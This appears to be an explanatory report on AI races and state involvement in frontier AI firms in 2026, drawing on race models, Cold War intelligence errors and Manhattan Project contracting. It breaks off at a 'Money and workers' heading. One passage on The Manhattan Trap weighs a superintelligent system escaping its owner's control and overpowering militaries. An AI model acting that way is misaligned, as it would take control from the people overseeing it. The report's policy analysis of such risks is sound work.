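# Strategic technology races and government involvement in private AI firms

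## What government involvement means and what would justify it

Government involvement in strategic industry is the use of state power, beyond the ordinary law that binds every company, to steer private firms whose products affect national security. Governments have intervened in atomic energy, microchips, encryption and satellites, usually because they believed that a technology would decide a contest with a rival. In late 2026 the firms at issue are the few private companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Officials call their technology decisive, and the United States in particular is testing how far it may direct them.

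American policy is unsettled. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House unveiled both documents on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Earlier that year, the same administration had required the American company Anthropic to suspend access to one of its Claude models. In June, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on little, both floated partial public ownership of AI firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

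Commentators disagree even more. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. That label relies on a contested comparison with nuclear technology. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), answers that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, always with the same argument about powerful technology. Thierer is right that the argument is old, but whether it was sometimes correct depends on the historical cases.

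### What makes a technology strategic

People often use the word "strategic" to close a discussion. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, object to exactly this, and offer a definition that someone could apply and get the answer "no". Their starting point is the externality, an effect on other people that the market does not price. A firm that looks only at its own returns will produce too much of a good with harmful externalities and too little of one with helpful ones. An asset is strategic, on their account, to the extent that it has important externalities over which nations compete:

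strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military weight. Externality is the gap between what firms or armed forces would do on their own and what would be best for the country. Nationalisation, the third factor, is the degree to which the effects stay inside one nation instead of spreading to everyone. The name is unfortunate because nationalisation ordinarily means the state taking ownership of a private firm or its assets. Outside the formula, this report uses the word in its ordinary sense.

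The factors multiply, so if any one is zero, the product is zero. Ding and Dafoe give aircraft engines a one on each factor. Air forces and airlines depend on them. The know-how takes decades to build and spills over to suppliers and the military, so a manufacturer that counts only its own sales will invest too little. And the skill stays with engineers and factories in a few countries. High-end fashion, one of the goods the paper contrasts with engines, also has skilled clusters that rivals find hard to copy. But one state's lead in fashion doesn't make another less safe, so its importance, and therefore the product, is close to zero. Machine guns clearly matter in war, but an army can buy them from any of several makers, which leaves little for the state to correct.

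Frontier AI scores high on importance. It also scores high on externality, because most victims of a cyberattack are not the AI company's customers. The third factor is harder to judge. A company can keep a model private, but people who know its methods can take that knowledge elsewhere, and anything it publishes helps every country. The answer probably differs between chips, models and published research, which is a reason to doubt claims that "AI" is strategic if they don't specify which part.

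Ding and Dafoe warn against treating the label as enough to justify intervention. Even a clear high score is only a reason to expect that private decisions will fall short of the national interest. It is not evidence that officials would decide better, or that any particular power is the right one to use.

### What a frontier AI firm sells

A frontier AI firm trains models at or near the highest current capability and mostly sells access to them. According to the market-research company Sacra, Anthropic offers Claude through its own applications and a developer platform, and customers use it to answer questions, analyse documents, edit files and run code. Frontier firms normally keep the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a firm can cut off a customer's access but can't stop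 a thief who has copied the weights from using them.

Anthropic's revenue and spending commitments are large, and its products age quickly. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, and that it has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. More than 80 per cent of its revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which draws on the document an American firm files before it sells shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month. A month's delay to a new model would not cost the company all of that, because the old models would keep selling, but it would still matter.

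The models are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, because the same skills serve both. A model that reads code well enough to find a security flaw can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it. Anthropic sells coding tools to businesses and has also used its restricted Mythos model with partners to find and close vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the government's treatment of such models to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement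 among states on exports of dual-use goods. The comparison is imperfect because a laser built for one purpose is a distinct product, whereas a single general model can do both office work and vulnerability research.

### Six forms of involvement

From lightest to heaviest, a government's options run roughly as follows.

1. With information and testing, officials learn what a firm is building and examine it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary version, in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold, before other trusted partners receive it.
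2. Through purchase, the state becomes a customer and gains influence from its money and its contract terms. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
3. By limits on distribution, the state tells a firm who may not have its product. An export control does this for foreign countries or foreign nationals, and the instruction to Anthropic to suspend access to a model was a more sweeping case.
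4. Under compelled priority, a firm must serve government orders ahead of its other customers, whether it wants the work or not. The main American statute for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950.
5. Part ownership gives the state shares, with or without votes or special rights. Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM when Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for doing the same with AI companies.
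6. Under full ownership and operation, the state takes over the firm or its assets and runs the work itself. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property but does not otherwise limit what the government can take, notes Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, though shareholders could argue that a president needed Congress's approval first.

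The order is only approximate. A large enough customer can have more influence over a company than a passive shareholder, and the legal label can mislead. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls what grew out of it a de facto licensing system, and The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access regardless of the text. In the path that the Cairo Review article considers most likely for the United States, the government first gains visibility, then sets conditions on release, then integrates firms with defence work, and resorts to seizure only in a crisis. The article calls the middle of this path soft nationalisation, in which the state gains control over a firm's decisions through many smaller powers while ownership stays private.

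Ownership and control can also be separated in the heavier forms of government involvement. Porcaro gives the example of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of it for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still hire and fire the board. Anthropic's planned structure separates ownership from control much further. One special share lets a trust appoint a majority of directors, another carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, and neither has a claim on the company's economic value. A government that seized just those two shares might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hopes to list. Porcaro concedes that the approach is novel, that courts might be sceptical of it and that engineers could leave. The loss of engineers may be the most serious problem, because a government cannot seize employees.

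A state can also own and operate AI without taking over a private company. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal propose publicly owned data centres, cloud services and models alongside private ones, together with utility-style regulation of the industry. This approach ranks with the heaviest form of involvement in the burden it places on the state, but much lower in what it takes from existing owners.

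### Four questions and a test

Cases as different as a reactor and a chatbot can be compared only by asking the same four questions about each. What was the security problem? What power did the state use? What did the state gain? What did the firm and the public lose because the state used that power? Separating the first two questions helps because officials sometimes respond to one problem with a power that legislators designed for another. The state's gain is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had not used the power, and this is usually the hardest of the four answers to establish.

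Those answers provide the evidence for a four-condition test of whether government involvement is justified. The first condition is that there must be a real security harm or gain that the firm will not address itself, just as economists identify why a market fails before they recommend intervention. Firms do address some harms themselves. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, so the case for a government ban on that release was weak. The Cairo Review argues instead that a company which withholds a model as too dangerous has already accepted the main premise of state control. Anthropic has gone further, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.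 Both readings can be right, because a firm may be careful with one model and still face commercial pressure when recent releases bring in most of its revenue and a month of caution loses customers to a competitor.

The state must also be able to do better than the firm, which a genuine threat does not guarantee. The American record in 2026 is uneven. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In mid-October Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Sitaraman and Pascal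 would treat such weakness as a reason to hire, since in their view years of contracting out have weakened the government's capacity. Their argument is reasonable over a decade but weaker for a decision due next month.

The next condition is that no lighter measure would work. According to the Congressional Research Service, voluntary testing could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. Observers can check for each of these problems, and each has a modest remedy, such as requiring developers to submit models, broadening the criteria or lengthening the review, so none of them directly justifies government ownership. Advocates of a technology race tend to want this condition relaxed because they argue that trying lighter measures first wastes time the country does not have.

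Finally, the benefits have to outweigh the harms. Anthropic told investors that government actions and attitudes could bring lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Companies have reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic is exposed to these harms, not that they have already happened. The harms to the public are less visible. The Cairo Review argues that customers who fear Washington may cut off an American model have a reason to prefer open-source models, especially Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service points out that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems would attract attackers. Much of the evidence for the benefits is secret, and outsiders can't assume that it is strong. It seems reasonable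 to ask for more evidence when a measure is more burdensome and harder to undo.

### Matching the form to the concern

A security concern can pass this test for one form of involvement and fail it for another, because each form acts on a different part of the problem. Suppose officials do not know whether a new model can break into power stations. They can find out by testing it, whereas a purchase contract might not give them that information, and a shareholding would do so only if it included a right to inspect. If they already know that the model can do this and the firm plans to release it anyway, more testing would not help, and they need the power to limit its distribution. If the worry is that a foreign intelligence service will steal the model's weights, the remedy is better security at the data centre, because a change of ownership would not in itself make the weights harder to steal.

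Ding and Dafoe allow for this by distinguishing three sources of strategic value. A cumulative logic applies where early investment builds a lead that latecomers struggle to close. An infrastructure logic applies where a technology improves the performance of many other sectors, and a dependency logic applies where a country relies on a foreign supplier it cannot easily replace. Research funding suits the cumulative logic, wide adoption suits the infrastructure logic, and stockpiles or a second supplier suit the dependency logic. A government that responded to dependency by restricting its own firms' exports would be right that the asset is strategic but would have chosen the wrong policy.

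Military access is the most obvious justification for a heavier form of involvement. If the armed forces need a model and its maker will sell on acceptable terms, purchase is enough. If the maker refuses, officials may turn to compelled priority, but they would first have to show that no other vendor could do the job. That is harder when eight companies have already agreed to supply classified networks. Public shareholding has the weakest link to security of the six forms. Trump presented it to reporters as making Americans partners in "this revolution", which is an argument about who shares in the profits. The argument may be a good one, but a share that carries only a right to dividends gives officials no warning of a dangerous model and no power to delay it.

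## How a technology race is supposed to justify state action

A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects to lose something important if the other gets there first. Advocates of government involvement in AI firms often start from such a race, usually saying only that China is close behind and so Washington has to act. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump has put the argument more briefly, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

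Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology will give whoever gets it first a large and lasting advantage.
2. A rival is close enough to get it first.
3. Private firms, left alone, will move too slowly or let too much leak.
4. The state can fix this.

The conclusion needs all four, and evidence for one does little for the others.

### What evidence each premise needs

The claim of a large and lasting advantage usually rests on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what it would take for such a system to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be sudden, because other states could keep pace with a gradual one. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because its owner could not dominate a country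 that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The relevant evidence is therefore about AI's ability to find submarines and mobile launchers or stop missiles in flight, not its scores on coding tests. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

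The claim that a rival is close combines a claim about ability with a claim about intent. Chips, data centres and the quality of released models are evidence of ability, while a plan, a budget or unusual secrecy around one project would be evidence of intent. A state can have the means to race without racing, and outsiders can generally count equipment more easily than they can learn what a government has decided.

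Anthropic's spending commitments make it hard to argue that private firms are too slow. An advocate of state action would have to name security-relevant work that the firms neglect because it is unprofitable. The argument about leaks is stronger, because the theft of a model's weights could harm the country much more than the company. Records of actual thefts and audits of the firms' defences would test this argument.

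The premise that the state can do better gets the least attention. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project, a government operation with extreme secrecy, still leaked key information to the Soviet Union. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things an American national AI project would have to do: keep its lead, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building a system with the wrong goals, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the result to seize power at home. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 48 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is invented and the seven are surely not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly the overall chance falls as requirements are added. Barnett and Scher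 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but an advocate of a national project would still need an answer to each item.

### A model of racing and safety

Racing may also make the technology itself more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this problem, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions. It uses these quantities:

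- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a number that chance picks from the range 0 to *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
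- *Δ* (delta) is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

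Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5. Team A has capability 0.8 and team B has 0.5, and both know this, so *Δ* = 0.3. If A begins with complete safety, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and B can beat it with any safety level just below 0.7. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.7 to B, while letting A succeed is worth only 0.5, so B lowers its safety and A has to respond. The undercutting stops when A's safety falls to 0.6. B could then win only by going below 0.3, which is worth at most 0.3, and conceding is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. B therefore no longer gains by undercutting, and A wins with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

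In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ*/*e* is more than 1. If enmity rises to 1 in the example, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but B's capability is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

What the teams know also affects their choices. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so A in the original example picks 0.53 and the chance of disaster is 47 per cent. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. This is because giving up a small amount of safety raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds the same amount of danger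 in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is 1 in the example, so no team cuts corners.

Those figures are for one particular pair of teams. Averaged over every capability the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
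|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity raises the risk under all three conditions. More teams usually raise it too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take big risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Whether the risk is lower when teams know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on the other numbers, as the first and last rows show.

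Nobody knows the right value of *e* or *µ* for the United States and China, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to lower the risk, which gives a government a reason to combine domestic AI projects for safety rather than speed. But if it combines them to beat a foreign rival, and the rival becomes more hostile, the increased enmity counteracts the benefit of having fewer teams.

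### Later models of races between states

The 2013 model leaves out luck: the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of its structure for a race between two states but let the weaker one win sometimes. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

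exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) / [exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) + exp(*m* × *kⱼ*)]

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is "decisiveness", the extent to which a small lead settles the race. When *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time. When *m* = 50, the same lead wins 99 per cent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues when both sides know each other's capability.

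In both models, enmity raises risk and complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge. The models differ on whether it is dangerous for rivals to learn about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge raises risk when enmity is high, at least when capability matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when the race is decisive, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge becomes safer once *m* drops below about 6. They also find that risk rises if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own, since each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

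A bigger lead can make a race more dangerous in another of Trager's models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where states can wait and learn more before they use a risky technology. A hostile rival that is behind but still capable will cut corners to gamble on winning, and the danger falls if it draws level. An experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had a similar result. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the one behind holds off unless it catches up. In the worked example, by contrast, a bigger lead always made the leader safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses that logic when he argues that America should build a lead and use part of it for safety work. But a government that widens its lead over a determined competitor might gain time for its own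 safety work and also make the competitor more reckless. Rendall and colleagues also object that a lead helps only if the government that holds it wants to use it for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

### The German bomb and the bomber and missile gaps

In all of these models, states respond to what they believe about a rival, and in several famous cases American beliefs were badly wrong. The physicists who urged Washington to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, so the fear was reasonable in 1939. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme, largely because it would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The American project was only then becoming large, and by 1944 it had taken up about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Germany never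 built a bomb, or even a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about German work, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

The "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s rested on a mistaken American intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 M-4s, the jet bomber behind much of the alarm, and it built only 93 in total. Over roughly the same years, the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers.

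The "missile gap" came next. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when better intelligence arrived, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They read Khrushchev's bluff as an attempt to persuade America that it was too far behind to compete, but it had the opposite effect. The US build-up continued after the correction, and by 1965 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

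These cases are famous because they were mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often intelligence gets a race right. Officials have also underestimated rivals. American estimates gave the Soviet Union about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Sputnik, the first satellite, surprised Washington in 1957 because President Eisenhower's government had underestimated Soviet progress. The record justifies asking how recent the evidence is and whether anyone has checked it since the spending began, but not assuming that a rival is always further behind than it looks. A reliable report on the German bomb in late 1942 would have removed the original reason for hurrying.

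### The United States and China in late 2026

China is a long way behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use energy less efficiently. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and China could spread its work across many smaller centres, but the hardware race is still not close.

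American officials describe the situation similarly, though they have a policy to defend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and related technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they had ordered few. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

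Chinese models are closer to American ones than would be expected from their hardware, and Washington blames distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. One US official called it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

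If the American account is right, it supports the worry that private firms let too much leak, but it otherwise weakens the race argument. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is better evidence that China can follow than that it could get ahead. It also shortens any lead. A faster American project would give followers a better model to copy unless the firms also controlled access more tightly, for instance by detecting and blocking accounts that collect outputs in bulk.

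China's intentions are harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies that stand to benefit. Rendall and colleagues are critics of racing, and public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. But nobody has produced strong public evidence that such a programme exists, and the burden of proof should fall on those who use it to justify spending or new powers.

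The two governments are also talking, with modest results. Their AI talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders also differed on rules for AI in general. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).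 A promise that can't be checked doesn't give either country much reason to slow down. An incident channel is still useful, because it could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Unlike critics who doubt that there is a race, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that advocates of racing need: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a state that believed both should not want to race.

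If the assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Secrecy would be hard to keep at that scale, and if Chinese spies got in, China would keep pace and the United States would lose its lead. Keeping the spies out would give China more reason to use force. The United States could also lose control of the system, which would be able to overpower its owner's army as well as any other. The sudden jump in capability that a decisive advantage requires would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control held, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to protect.

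Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the first number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the column.) If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. This is why they say verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

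But that low threshold depends on the numbers chosen. In another example from the same paper, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The two outcomes are treated as equally bad, so America builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China going ahead fell below 10 per cent, so America would have to be more than 90 per cent confident of Chinese restraint. It is easy to imagine an inspection system that provides 11 per cent confidence, but providing 90 per cent would be a serious technical and political undertaking.

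The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that an agreement not to build superintelligence would be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread. They think superintelligence is different because it would need enormous data centres that outsiders can see. Epoch AI's work on Horinger suggests that they are right about the data centres' visibility. Yet the size of a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is training there, and the companies that might build superintelligence already use very large centres for ordinary commercial models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would be harder if training were spread over several sites or needed less computing power. In the model of competing firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm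 would prefer to stop if its rivals stop, but when firms can't observe one another properly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes that another will quit first.

Katzke and Futerman's prediction of an attack is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think a visible leap in capability might change that. And many people who want America to stay ahead want a general lead in chips and software, not a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that such a lead is a separate policy, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

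The reply weakens their optimism about a treaty more than their criticism of racing. An advocate who says that China can't be trusted to stop still has to explain how an American project would avoid the dangers of a decisive advantage. Smaller agreements may also be possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if limits on development fail. But before Washington could promise Beijing any limits on development, it would have to know what American companies are training. That is a reason to require disclosure and testing even if a government doesn't believe it has to win a race.

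## Atomic energy: the state takes over a whole field

A mistaken fear of a German bomb led the United States to build an entire industry under state ownership. From 1942 the Army paid for atomic plants that private companies built and ran. In 1946 Congress made the government's ownership permanent and also put most knowledge of the subject under state control. It did not let companies own power reactors until 1954.

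### The Army and its contractors

Einstein's warning to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a small exploratory committee, which achieved little until British calculations suggested that a bomb was practical. In June 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. General Leslie Groves took command that September.

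Nobody yet knew the best way to make the explosive material, so the Army paid for several methods at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plants used different processes to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element also usable in a bomb. Universities ran the laboratories. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory worked out the science behind the reactors, and the University of California ran Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Industrial companies, including Union Carbide at Oak Ridge and DuPont at Hanford, ran the plants.

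Such plants are "government-owned, contractor-operated". The state pays for the plant and owns it and its output, while a company supplies the managers and engineers. This way, the Army got the skills of American industry without taking over any existing firm.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, the physicist Henry Smyth uses the DuPont contract as his example of how these arrangements worked. The Army had first given the engineering to Stone and Webster, but by October 1942 the job had become too complicated for one company, and Groves wanted DuPont to take the plutonium work.

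At the end of October he told DuPont's officials that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, but the company was reluctant. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history by the US Department of Energy, its experts visited Chicago in November and estimated that regular production might begin in 1945 if everything went well, though the odds were poor. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium in total, and the planned factory was meant to make about a pound a day, according to a memorandum between the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago (the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*).

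DuPont accepted in December 1942. The government would own the plant. It bought or leased the land, supplied the uranium and took the plutonium on delivery.

The government also paid for the work, under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract that reimbursed DuPont's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. The fee was one dollar, whatever the work cost. DuPont also had to return any part of its overhead allowance that it didn't spend. After the First World War, critics had called the company one of the "merchants of death", and its leaders did not want anyone to accuse them of war profiteering again.

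Other contractors did take a profit. Stone and Webster's interim agreement for Oak Ridge set a fee of $2.9 million, about 0.8 per cent of the estimated construction costs of $346 million (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2012). The fee was a fixed sum because a percentage of costs would reward a contractor for spending more. A fixed fee removes that incentive but doesn't reward the contractor for saving money, so the government has to monitor the spending itself.

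The government bore the risk too. Groves explained in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025), that no group of insurers could have covered the plant, because they would have had to share secret details with one another to spread the risk, and nobody could have told them how likely an accident was or how long its effects would last. According to the memorandum, losing cooling water for a few seconds could burst a reactor and spread radioactive smoke. The government therefore promised to hold DuPont harmless and set up a fund for smaller claims.

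DuPont gave the government all patent rights from the work. In return, the company insisted on running the project its own way, although Chicago's scientists reviewed its main technical decisions. That independence proved valuable. The memorandum planned for 1,500 fuel tubes in each reactor, but DuPont's engineers added about 500 more as a margin of safety. When the first large reactor started in September 1944, one of its by-products absorbed enough neutrons to shut it down. Operators overcame the problem by loading fuel into the extra tubes.

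The contract did not name the product. A separate top-secret letter defined it, according to the Hagley Museum and Library's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*. DuPont declared that it had no opinion on whether plutonium would work as a weapon. Its responsibility ended at delivery, and it did not ask for any say over how the plutonium was used.

Groves recalled that the government paid DuPont its one-dollar fee soon after Japan surrendered, and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* dates the payment to 1950. The government owned the factories, but it still had to persuade a company to run them. DuPont asked for a replacement in September 1945, turned down a plea from the Secretary of War and left by the end of October 1946. General Electric took over Hanford. DuPont returned in 1950 to build and run the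 Savannah River plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for a dollar, but only after asking President Truman for a letter confirming that national security required it.

### Money and workers

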